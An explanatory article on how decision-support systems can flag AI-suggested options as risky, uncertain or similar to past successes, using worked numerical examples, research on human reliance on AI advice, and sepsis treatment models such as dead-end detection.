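# Showing Decision-Makers Which AI-Suggested Options Are Risky, Uncertain or Similar to Past Successes

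## What do the three kinds of flag tell a decision-maker?

A decision-support system is software that informs or advises a person who makes the final choice. Airlines have used such systems to assign aircraft to gates, and loan officers use them to check applicants. Many current systems use machine-learning models, which developers fit to past cases to predict what will happen in new ones. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys experiments in which the software supplies a prediction or recommendation and the person may follow or ignore it. Designers often prefer this arrangement to full automation in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice, where a failure can do great damage.

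The system often offers several options, such as three doses of a drug or three staffing plans, and its interface can flag some of them. A risk flag marks an option with too high a chance of serious harm, even if its average outcome looks good. An uncertainty flag marks an option whose predicted outcome depends more on the model's assumptions than on data about similar cases. A past-success flag marks an option that resembles actions that preceded good outcomes in similar cases. A decision-maker can't infer what one flag would show from the other two.

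### Three options

Suppose a system offers options A, B and C for the same case and scores each with one formula, in which P stands for probability:

value = 100 × P(success) − 1,000 × P(severe harm)

A success earns 100 points and a severe harm costs 1,000, so one severe harm cancels ten successes.

| Option | Chance of success | Chance of severe harm | Range of model estimates of success | Similar past cases | Value | Flag |
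|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 6% | 78% to 82% | 400 | 20 | Risk |
| B | 85% | 1% | 55% to 97% | 4 | 75 | Uncertainty |
| C | 74% | 1% | 72% to 76% | 900, of which 666 succeeded | 64 | Past success |

The range of estimates comes from running several versions of the model on the same case. All of them fit the past data about equally well. Option B is flagged even though it has the highest value, because the formula uses the 85% as given, without accounting for how much the versions disagree.

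### Probability and severity

People call something risky when it is likely to go wrong, and also when it would do great harm if it did. Burning toast is common but does little damage, while a kitchen fire is rare but can destroy the house. Official definitions combine likelihood and severity. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Framing Risk* (2023) similarly defines it as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences.

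Someone who looked only at success would rank A above C. Over a hundred uses, A produces six more successes than C, which add 600 points, but also five more severe harms, which subtract 5,000, so C scores higher. This ranking depends on how many points people decide a severe harm should subtract. A would overtake C only if that number were below 120, slightly more than the 100 points a success adds.

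The case for a separate risk flag is that option A's average is still positive, at 20, after the formula subtracts the harm, and many people do not want to choose by averages when one outcome is a catastrophe. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026), a set of lecture notes, distinguishes the risk-neutral agent, who picks the option with the best average, from the risk-averse agent, who picks the one with the best floor. The floor here is the value-at-risk, the largest value that an option reaches with at least a chosen probability. If that probability is 95% and an ordinary failure scores 0, options B and C have a floor of 0, because severe harm follows in only 1% of cases. Option A does severe harm in 6% of cases, more than the 5% the rule ignores, so its floor is the severe harm itself, a loss of 1,000 points.

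If the person had chosen 90% instead, all three floors would be 0 and this rule would give no reason to flag A. The flag therefore depends on a limit that somebody has to set, and the general frameworks do not set it. NIST leaves risk tolerance to organisations because the acceptable level varies with the use, the sector and the law. In the example, any ceiling on severe harm between 1% and 6% flags only A. Somebody must also decide what counts as severe. One place to start is the AI Act's list of "serious incidents", which includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. However, that list concerns failures of AI systems in general and was not written for ranking options.

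### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the outcome itself, which more examples of the same kind would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". A person who knows no Swahili might put both at fifty-fifty, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word.

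Advice between people has the same two sources of doubt. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who asks an aunt what a luxury house in the city is worth. The aunt is an estate agent used to rural homes, and she answers with a wide price range. The range is wide partly because the prices of such houses vary and partly because she has hardly ever priced one.

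Option C's uncertainty is mostly aleatoric. About a quarter of similar cases failed, the versions of the model agree closely, and another 900 cases would probably leave the estimate near 74%. Option B has only four similar past cases, which can't produce a success rate of 85%, so that estimate must come largely from less similar cases and the assumption that B follows the same pattern. B's estimate of severe harm also rests on little evidence. If the true rate were 10%, there would still be about a two-in-three chance of seeing no severe harm in four cases. An uncertainty flag on B is therefore a reason to doubt its apparent safety as well as its apparent success.

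Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on the model. Someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict its fall better than chance, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty* uses that case to argue that the distinction has a clear meaning only within a given model of the situation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two groups of cases overlap when the data contain one measurement but separate when a second is added. Holstein's aunt might find that city prices vary less than she thought once she knows which street the house is on. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats the boundary as a decision about where to stop refining the model, and it adds ontological uncertainty, doubt about whether the analyst has chosen the right variables and categories. If "success" in the example left out an outcome that matters to the person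 concerned, no column of the table would show it.

Researchers also disagree about what "epistemic uncertainty" should mean. In *Position*, a critique of the two-way split, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider a model left with only two possibilities, that an event is certain to happen or that it is certain not to. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if it means how many possibilities remain. If it means distance from the training data, the answer depends on how much data lies nearby. Option B would count as highly uncertain under all three definitions, because its estimates disagree, cover a wide range and are based on only four precedents, but two systems could well flag a less extreme option differently. Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof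 and colleagues cite tests in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so a display with one figure for each may show nearly the same quantity twice.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) proposes starting from the decision instead, and measuring uncertainty by the loss a person should expect after making the best choice their current beliefs allow. This helps show when B's flag matters. B and C have the same estimated chance of severe harm, so on that estimate B is the better choice whenever its true success rate exceeds 74%, and its range of 55% to 97% includes rates above and below that. B could be worth anything from 45 to 87 points, against 62 to 66 for C. If C's success rate were 40%, B's range would be just as wide but would not affect the choice between them. Deciding whether to find out more about B before choosing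 requires a separate calculation.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts predict. For example, it rains on 60% of the days given a 60% chance of rain. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) uses rain forecasts to show why calibration makes decisions simpler. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 for getting caught in the rain without one. At a 60% chance of rain, the average penalty is 0.04 for carrying the umbrella and 0.54 for leaving it at home. The two penalties are equal at a 10% chance, so a person with calibrated forecasts can take the umbrella whenever the forecast is higher.

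A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every day would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecast wouldn't help anyone make a decision about a particular day. Simeone proves more generally that a predictor is calibrated if it ignores everything about the case and always gives the overall frequency.

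Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. Among all the options that a system scores at 85%, 85% may succeed overall, even if those with only a handful of precedents succeed less often and well-documented ones succeed more often. A good calibration record for the whole system is therefore weak evidence that option B's own figure is accurate.

### Resemblance to past cases

Option C's flag is based on 900 similar past cases, of which 666 (74%) succeeded. A person could, in principle, look up those cases, which makes the flag easier to check than a model's internal estimate. Lai and colleagues mention a tool that lets pathologists search for similar images while diagnosing prostate cancer. It is loosely related to the past-success flag at best, because it supports diagnosis, while the flag concerns actions and how they turned out.

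The "similar to past successes" flag depends on two choices that the screen may not show. The first is which features make cases similar. Nine hundred patients of the same age and sex may still differ in the one respect that decides whether a drug is safe. The second is how high the success rate must be, since 234 of those 900 cases did not succeed. Even a high success rate doesn't show whether the action caused the successes or whether most of those cases would have gone well anyway.

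### Options with more than one flag

An option can be both familiar and dangerous. If option A's past cases match its estimates, about 320 of the 400 succeeded and about 24 ended in severe harm. Its success rate is higher than C's, so a system that counted only successes would give A a past-success flag as well as its risk flag. In the example, only C has a past-success flag, because the system also counts severe harms against an option's record. Similarly, a commuter who crosses the railway line every morning instead of using the bridge is doing something dangerous, despite a long history of arriving on time.

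An option can also be untried and safe. A manager who tries a new rota on a quiet weekday may have no idea how well it will work, but the worst result is some overtime. The situation limits the harm, so the manager can know this without data. Option B has no such limit. It has no risk flag because the model estimates a 1% chance of severe harm, but four cases are far too few to establish that figure. Like the 85%, the 1% must come largely from less similar cases and the model's assumptions. Without an uncertainty flag, a decision-maker could easily mistake the missing risk flag for evidence that the option is safe.

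Many systems show none of this. Hekler and Buettner (2026) report in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* that most diagnostic AI systems give a yes-or-no output or a risk score without explanation. They name LumineticsCore, which screens for eye disease caused by diabetes, and the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a dangerous reaction to infection. If the screen in the example showed only the chance of success, it would show 85% for B, 80% for A and 74% for C, and B would look the surest despite having the thinnest evidence. If it showed only the value, A would come last with a score of 20. An option with a 20% chance of success and no chance of severe harm would get the same score, but a person might have good reasons to treat the two differently. High scores can also be wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of an image classifier that wrongly labelled a picture "stone wall" with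 87.63% certainty.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman set out a respectable counterargument. If a person must choose now, with no chance to learn more, the source of the uncertainty may not matter, and a single probability can be enough. In that case, someone who accepts the formula and the model's estimates should take B, whether or not it is flagged. Distinguishing the sources of uncertainty becomes useful when the person can decline, wait or gather information first, as people in hospitals and offices often can, or when they have reason to doubt the estimates.

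### Following advice and overriding it

Researchers studying how people use such displays measure reliance, which is behaviour, separately from trust, which is an attitude. A driver may distrust a navigation app but follow it anyway because they have no map. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews studies of appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A driver relies on the app appropriately by taking its detour around a real traffic jam and ignoring its route down a closed road. Following the route down the closed road would be over-reliance, and staying in the jam out of distrust would be under-reliance.

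People can score well on a task without relying on the AI appropriately. A driver who always follows a navigation app that is right nine times in ten will do well but catch none of its errors. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what participants did, but 20 of those tested novices, so they provide limited evidence about doctors or engineers.

When the advice is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

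weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the house buyer first guesses $400,000, the aunt suggests $500,000, and the buyer settles on $450,000. The weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if the buyer had kept the first guess and 1 if the buyer had adopted the aunt's figure. Holstein and colleagues used this measure in experiments on house prices. Their participants saw a price range instead of a single figure, so the researchers treated its midpoint as the advice. They kept answers with a weight of up to 1.2 to allow for small overshoots. Separate options such as A, B and C have no halfway point, so researchers count how often people agree with the advice or switch to it.

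The formula doesn't include the true price. If the house later sells for $410,000, moving halfway towards the aunt's estimate raised the buyer's error from $10,000 to $40,000, but the weight of advice is still 0.5.

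## When can a flag improve a decision, and how is that measured?

A flag can improve a decision only if it changes what the person does. Decision theorists measure this potential as the value of information. It is the average result a person could get by making the best use of the information, minus the average result without it. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), this value is never below zero because the person can always ignore the information. In practice, people can still do worse if they misread the information or give it too much weight.

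### What it is worth to check option B

Option B had an estimated 85% chance of success but only four similar past cases. Suppose there is a 71.4% chance that its true success rate is 97% and a 28.6% chance that it is 55%, which averages to 85%. With a 1% chance of severe harm, B is worth 87 points if the true rate is 97% and 45 if it is 55%. Option C is worth 64 points either way.

Someone who wants the highest average and can't find out which case holds should still choose B, which averages 75, and loses 11 points on average if the flag scares them into choosing C. If they can find out first, they will choose B in the better case and C in the worse one:

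0.714 × 87 + 0.286 × 64 ≈ 80.4

Checking is therefore worth about 5.4 points. It helps only the 28.6% of the time when the person discovers the worse case and takes 64 points instead of 45. If the time or money needed for the check is worth more than 5.4 points, they should skip it.

Real checks can also be wrong. B remains the better choice as long as the better case has more than about a 45% chance. If a check is right four times in five, a bad result lowers that chance from 71% to 38%. The person then switches to C, and the check is worth about 1.1 points. If the check is right only three times in four, a bad result leaves the chance just above the threshold, so the person would choose B whatever the result and the check is worth nothing.

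The chance of severe harm is worth checking as well as the success rate. B's lead over C disappears if B's chance of severe harm is 2.1% instead of 1%, and four past cases are too few to rule that out.

An uncertainty flag therefore helps only if the decision-maker can respond usefully. A doctor might order a test, wait for more data, pass the case to a colleague, or use information the model lacks, such as that the patient has stopped taking a drug still listed on their record. If she has ten seconds and nobody to ask, the flag may do little except unsettle her. A risk flag can help without further checking. Someone choosing between A and C on success rates alone would choose A, so a flag that leads them to choose C instead is worth 44 points.

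### When the person does better than the system

Handing flagged cases to a person helps only if the person is more accurate on them than the system. Suppose a system advises on 100 cases, flags 20, and is right on 78 of the 80 unflagged cases and 12 of the 20 flagged ones, or 90 in all. If the person gets 14 of the flagged cases right, the total rises to 92, but if they get only 10 right, it falls to 88. The person could be much less accurate than the system overall and still help, because they decide only the flagged cases.

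Researchers call this kind of gain complementarity. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines it as decisions that are better with human involvement than without it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which the person and the system together must do better than either does alone.

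*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. One possible reason is that cases that are hard for a model, such as a blurred photograph, are often hard for people too. In an experiment on predicting incomes by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, showing people the model's confidence did not improve decisions. They suggested that one reason was that people lacked knowledge beyond what the model had.

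A flag can add little when the AI is already far more accurate than the people using it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Even a perfectly rational person who saw both the AI's answers and the participants' own would have scored only slightly higher than the AI alone, so no display could have added much. Guo and colleagues concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity.

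*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) examines whether the person has information that the system hasn't used, and vice versa. A nurse at the bedside can see that a patient looks worse than the chart suggests. An online study participant who reads the same few columns of data as the model can add only general knowledge, so a flag that doesn't improve decisions in such an experiment might still help the nurse.

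### Dislike of risk and of unknown probabilities

So far the person has wanted the highest average, but many people don't. For someone who accepts the estimates and will use B or C only once, disliking risk is no reason to choose C. B has an 85% chance of success and C has a 74% chance, and each has a 1% chance of severe harm. Uncertainty about B's true success rate doesn't matter for a single use, because the 85% already accounts for it.

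Uncertainty about B's true rate does matter over many uses. An organisation that used B a hundred times would expect about 8,700 points if the true rate were 97% and 4,500 if it were 55%, while using C would earn about 6,400. A cautious manager might reasonably give up B's higher average of 7,500 to avoid a 29% chance of expecting only 4,500. She would probably do better to try B ten times and switch to C if B failed three times or more.

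Other people object to the 0.714 because four cases are hardly enough to establish it. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of options whose probabilities are unknown. Someone who refuses to put a probability on B's two cases, and compares the options by the lowest result in each range, would choose C, whose lowest result is 62 points, over B, whose lowest is 45. Choosing C is an error if they accept the 0.714, want the highest average and avoid B only because the flag makes it look unpleasant. The choice is easier to defend if they have reason to distrust the model's figures or would have to answer to others for the worst result.

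Theorists disagree about whether ambiguity aversion can be rational in itself. The standard theory, from the statistician Leonard Savage, requires people to act as if they had a definite probability for every event. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) defend that standard for experiments and ask researchers who reject it to justify an alternative with equal rigour. In practice, people who dislike ambiguity may have the most to gain from a check. Someone who would otherwise settle for C's 64 points gains 16.4 on average by checking B, again taking the 0.714 as given.

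### Measures of decision quality

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of the 22 studies they reviewed used it. Accuracy doesn't show how people used the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a system that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions. Someone who follows seven of the ten recommendations could get anywhere from four to ten right, depending on which seven they follow.

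If they chose the seven at random, they would average 5.8 correct decisions. Following nine at random would raise that to 6.6, although they would be no better at spotting mistakes. More generally, Schoeffer et al. point out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that following more advice raises expected accuracy when people's overrides are unrelated to whether the advice is right. This holds for any system that is right more than half the time on such decisions.

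Many studies therefore report separately how often people follow right advice and how often they override wrong advice. Even these rates can mislead, because a person who agrees with the system may have reached the same answer alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers can't infer reliance in such cases. Researchers can address this by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice. They can then count how often people switch when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right (relative AI reliance), and how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong (relative self-reliance). *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both measures.

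Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people who give an answer before seeing the AI's advice may cling to that first answer, and that many real decisions don't include this step because the advice is on the screen from the start.

A study that uses the weight of advice also needs to report how far people's final estimates were from the truth. When nobody knows the truth, researchers often compare decisions with expert judgement instead. Mishra and colleagues had three independent car experts decide whether each asking price in their experiment was reasonable. Medicine has the same difficulty. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) scores choices by how often they were "optimal", so somebody first has to decide which treatments are optimal. If the experts share a mistaken habit, a flag that helps people avoid it will lower those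 people's scores.

### Following less advice or spotting bad advice

A display can reduce over-reliance just by making people reject more advice, whether right or wrong. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right on 80.

| Display | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 72 | 16 | 76 |
| General warning | 56 | 12 | 64 |
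| Selective flag | 72 | 12 | 80 |

The general warning and the selective flag both reduce over-reliance from 16 cases to 12. But the general warning makes people 20 percentage points less likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong, so they make 12 fewer correct decisions. The selective flag helps them recognise wrong advice, so they make four more correct decisions. A study that measured only over-reliance would miss this difference. Even with the selective flag, people make only 80 correct decisions, the same number they would have made by always following the system.

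*Beyond Recommender* (2024) found an effect similar to that of the general warning. When participants sorted news articles into categories, an AI acting as devil's advocate made them less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice, whether the AI performed well or badly.

Displays can also make people agree with the AI more often. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. All had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or both.

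Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the simplest display to 66.9% with the richest. With the richest display, participants followed correct advice more often (77.4% vs. 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% vs. 43.8%). Across the four displays, the fall in overriding could have been due to chance, but in a pooled comparison the separate verdicts reduced overriding from 41.9% to 35.8%. Participants seem mostly to have become more willing to agree with the AI, which raised accuracy because the AI was usually right. Always agreeing would have raised it further, to 75%.

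The separate verdicts had this effect when they agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Agreement often is evidence outside the experiment, and participants may have relied on it out of habit.

Whether Mishra's participants relied on the AI too much depends on the definition. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several criteria for excessive reliance, including accepting advice more often than it is right and accepting wrong advice more often than right advice. The participants met neither criterion, since they followed 69.5% of the advice when 75% of it was right, and they followed right advice more often than wrong advice. But they followed about 61% of the wrong advice.

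Guo and colleagues measure how much people rely on a system separately from how well they choose when to rely on it. Suppose a person and a system disagree on 20 yes-or-no cases, and the system is right on 12. A person who could tell when the system was right would side with it on those 12 cases and get all 20 right. Another person might also side with it 12 times, but on only eight of the cases where it is right. That person gets 12 right, the same as by always siding with the system. Both people rely on the system equally often, so the eight-case gap between them comes entirely from which cases they chose.

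Researchers can measure reliance on AI in real experiments by comparing participants' scores with a rational benchmark, the best expected score from choosing between the person's answer and the AI's with the information available. They then calculate the best score possible for someone who sides with the AI exactly as often as the participants did. The gap between that score and the benchmark is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The rest of the participants' shortfall is the loss from poor discrimination, which means failing to tell when the AI's answer is better than their own.

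This changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The researchers had suspected that explanations didn't help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that participants accepted the AI's answers too often, but found that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept. The benchmark may be too high, because Guo and colleagues calculated it as if the experiment's own data revealed every correct answer, but they reached the same conclusions with a more conservative estimate.

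### When researchers can call a choice faulty

A choice can turn out badly without being a mistake. Someone who picks the option with the best average result, based on the available figures, has chosen well even if that option then fails. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can fault participants' decisions only if the participants could have worked out the best choice, which requires knowing the payoffs and having enough information to estimate how likely each outcome is.

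In the main example, a participant decides whether to book a flight that may be late. Booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late. Not booking loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is late. With these payoffs, the participant should book whenever the chance of a delay is below about 36%. If both mistakes cost the same and both correct choices earned the same, the cut-off would be 50%. Booking at a 40% chance of delay is therefore a mistake with the example's payoffs but would be the best choice with equal ones.

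In another version, participants learn that the model is 80% accurate and see its "confidence", but nobody tells them how often flights are late or exactly what the confidence figure means. Without that information, they can't calculate the best choice. If they follow wrong advice, researchers can't tell whether they over-relied on the model or just guessed differently about how common delays are.

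A well-specified task also lets researchers investigate where people went wrong. Hullman and colleagues distinguish between starting with mistaken beliefs, misreading the display, updating beliefs wrongly and choosing badly given those beliefs. With an uncertainty flag, for example, a participant might think the system is hardly ever wrong, mistake the flag for a danger sign, give it too much weight, or understand it and still not check the suggestion.

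Few experiments meet this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies published between 2018 and 2021, taken from the survey by Lai and colleagues. In 39, the task had a correct answer and the framework applied, and all 39 included conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information to find the best choice in at least one condition, and 14 paid participants a flat rate. Mishra and colleagues also paid a fixed £2.50, so participants lost no money by misjudging a price. Randomised experiments of this kind can still show that a display changed accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that participants reasoned badly.

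But real tasks rarely come with known payoffs. Doctors have not agreed on how many unnecessary courses of antibiotics are worth prescribing to avoid one missed infection, and two patients might give different answers. When experimenters assign points to outcomes, they measure how well people pursue the experimenters' goals, which may not be the people's own. Hullman and colleagues accept that applying laboratory results to the outside world is always "a leap of faith". One approach they suggest is to find out what people in a particular setting value, then use those values as the payoffs in a second experiment.

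Researchers can also report how a flag's value depends on the harm each type of error does. In the table above, the general warning prevents 4 cases of following wrong advice but adds 16 cases of rejecting right advice. It is better than no flag if following wrong advice does more than four times as much harm as rejecting right advice. Where following wrong advice could kill someone and rejecting right advice causes a ten-minute delay, the display with the lowest accuracy could still be worth having.

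## How can a system find high-risk options, and do warnings lead to better choices?

To flag an option as high-risk, a system needs an estimate of the harm the option could do and a rule for how much harm is too much. The rule is easy to write, but the estimate is harder to get, especially when the harm appears days later, after the person has made other decisions.

### Three rules for raising a flag

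An expected-loss rule multiplies the chance of harm by its severity and flags an option when the product is too high. A probability rule flags an option when the chance of harm exceeds a set limit, however severe the harm would be. A worst-outcomes rule flags an option when the average of its worst few per cent of possible outcomes is too low. Statisticians call that average the conditional value-at-risk.

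| Option | Chance of severe harm | Expected loss from severe harm | Average of worst 5% of outcomes | Average of worst 10% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 60 | −1,000 | −600 |
| B | 1% | 10 | −200 | −100 |
| C | 1% | 10 | −200 | −100 |

Severe harm makes up a fifth of option B's worst 5% of outcomes. The rest are ordinary failures, which score 0, so the worst 5% average −200. Option A does severe harm in 6% of cases, so all of its worst 5% of outcomes are severe harm. A 5% ceiling on the chance of harm, a 30-point limit on expected loss and a −500 floor on the average of the worst 5% each flag only option A.

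The expected-loss and probability rules must rank these options the same way because the example has only one size of harm, but they can disagree when harms differ in size. Suppose option D has a 20% chance of a minor injury, scored as a loss of 100 points, and option E has a 0.5% chance of a disaster, scored as a loss of 10,000. The 5% ceiling flags only D. The 30-point limit flags only E, which has an expected loss of 50 points, compared with 20 for D. The worst-outcomes rule also flags only E, whose worst 5% of outcomes average −1,000 points, compared with −100 for D.

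Anyone using the worst-outcomes rule must also decide how many outcomes count as the worst. At 1%, options A, B and C all score −1,000, because severe harm fills the worst 1% of each. At 100%, the rule averages every outcome, which gives the original formula's values of 20, 75 and 64. Between these extremes, the rule is less brittle than the value-at-risk floor described earlier. When the person ignored the worst 10% of outcomes, that floor was 0 for all three options, but the average of the worst 10% still separates A from B and C.

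All three rules take B's 1% chance of severe harm as given. If the true chance were 10%, B's expected loss would be 100 points and its worst 5% of outcomes would average −1,000, so every rule would flag it.

### Estimating harm from past treatments

Much of the work on estimating which options are dangerous concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors in intensive care treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too little of either can leave the organs short of blood and too much can do serious damage, but nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient. Doctors also adjust the doses repeatedly, so a death may result partly from a decision made days earlier.

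Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning, a method for working out which actions lead to good results over a series of steps, to recommend sepsis treatments. Programs often learn this way by trial and error, but their model, the AI Clinician, learned from records of what doctors had already done in 17,083 intensive care admissions. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the model divides each patient's record into four-hour blocks and assigns each block to one of 750 states, which group patients in similar condition. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors make 25 possible treatments. For each state, the model estimates how well each treatment tends to turn out, counting survival at 90 days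 as a gain and death as a loss, and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

Komorowski and colleagues then examined 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the model's suggestions. The patients may have differed in ways the records left out, so this doesn't show that those doses saved lives.

The AI Clinician ranks treatments by their average result, which doesn't directly measure risk. A more direct way to find dangerous doses is to ask experts to list them. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. One was giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Another was giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient whose blood pressure was low. Doctors had made one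 of the four hazardous choices at about 2.2% of the 984,269 points in the records. The original AI Clinician recommended these choices 6% less often than doctors had made them, and a version penalized for them in training recommended them 12% less often.

A doctor can easily understand and check a flag based on a written rule, but the rule covers only hazards that somebody thought of. It may also flag too many cases. When blood pressure was low, doctors withheld treatment 54% of the time. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less ill by other measures, and suggest doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. Flagging every such case would often interrupt a deliberate decision.

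### Dead-ends

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to identify treatments to avoid, rather than the best one to give. If many similar patients died after receiving a treatment, that may be enough to show it is bad. Showing that a treatment is the best requires knowing how all the others would have turned out, and doctors can't try them all on sick patients.

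The method depends on the idea of a dead-end, a state from which the bad outcome is certain whatever anyone does next. Fatemi and colleagues illustrate this with a game on a grid. A player who enters one zone can keep choosing moves, but will drift to the "death gate" after a random number of them whatever they choose. A medical dead-end is a condition from which the patient will die under every possible course of treatment, so a warning is useful just before the patient reaches it.

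The method learns two value functions, which assign a number to each treatment *a* in each state *s*. To learn the first, Q_D, it scores a death as −1 and everything else as 0. To learn Q_R, it scores a recovery as 1 and everything else as 0. With perfect estimates, the two would have these meanings:

−Q_D(s, a) = lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a

Q_R(s, a) = highest achievable probability of recovery after treatment a

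The model works these out backwards from the end of each record. Suppose a treatment sent 30% of similar patients into a dead-end and 70% into a state where the best next treatment leaves a 10% chance of death. The lowest achievable probability of death is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, so Q_D is −0.37. Because the calculation assumes the best available care at every later step, later mistakes don't count against the treatment, and the real death rate could well be higher than 37%.

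If every patient eventually either dies or recovers, Q_R in this example must be 0.63, and it provides no information beyond Q_D. In practice, a separate neural network estimates each function from limited data, and both networks make errors. Fatemi and colleagues use Q_R to confirm the results from Q_D.

Their security condition turns the estimate into a limit on how often a decision rule may choose a treatment:

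π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the rule picks treatment *a* in state *s*. The rule could pick the treatment in the example at most 63% of the time. If a treatment leads to death or a dead-end at least 80% of the time, the rule may pick it at most 20% of the time.

The condition suits a computer program that chooses each treatment with a set probability. It gives little help to a doctor with one patient, who can't give a treatment 63% of the time. It also doesn't rank the options, since a treatment with a 37% chance of death might be the best one available to a very sick patient. In a true dead-end, the limit is zero for every treatment, so no decision rule can satisfy the condition.

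Fatemi and colleagues give a treatment a red flag when its Q_D is −0.25 or lower and its Q_R is 0.75 or lower, which means an estimated chance of death of at least 25% even with the best later care. A certain dead-end would have a Q_D of −1, so a red flag indicates high risk but does not mean the case is hopeless. The yellow thresholds, −0.15 and 0.85, give earlier warnings but more false ones. The method can also flag a patient's condition, rather than a particular treatment, by applying the same thresholds to the median value of all 25 treatments.

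Thresholds from one setting may be useless in another. If option A's 6% chance of severe harm were an estimate of this kind, its Q_D would be −0.06, and it wouldn't get even a yellow flag. About one in ten of the patients in these records died, so a 6% risk was not unusual for them, though it would be alarming for a routine operation.

### Tests on past records

Fatemi and colleagues used the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis and set aside a fifth for testing. In the test group, their method red-flagged more than 12% of the treatments that non-survivors received 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Survivors had almost no red flags over 72 hours in intensive care.

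Fatemi and colleagues then looked at 151 patients with enough data before and after the first flag. Patients who later died and those who survived had similar estimates before the flag, but the estimates diverged afterwards. The estimates began to fall four to eight hours before the flag. The treatments doctors gave also scored well below the safest five of the 25, which the researchers take as a sign that better ones were available. But that score comes from the same model that raised the flags, so it isn't independent evidence that another treatment would have worked.

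The records also make it hard to tell which deaths were inevitable. Fatemi and colleagues counted the last entry in the record of a patient who died as the death, even if staff had disconnected life support or the patient had asked for treatment to stop. If doctors withdrew care because they thought a case was hopeless, the model would learn that patients in that condition die, even if some could have survived with continued care.

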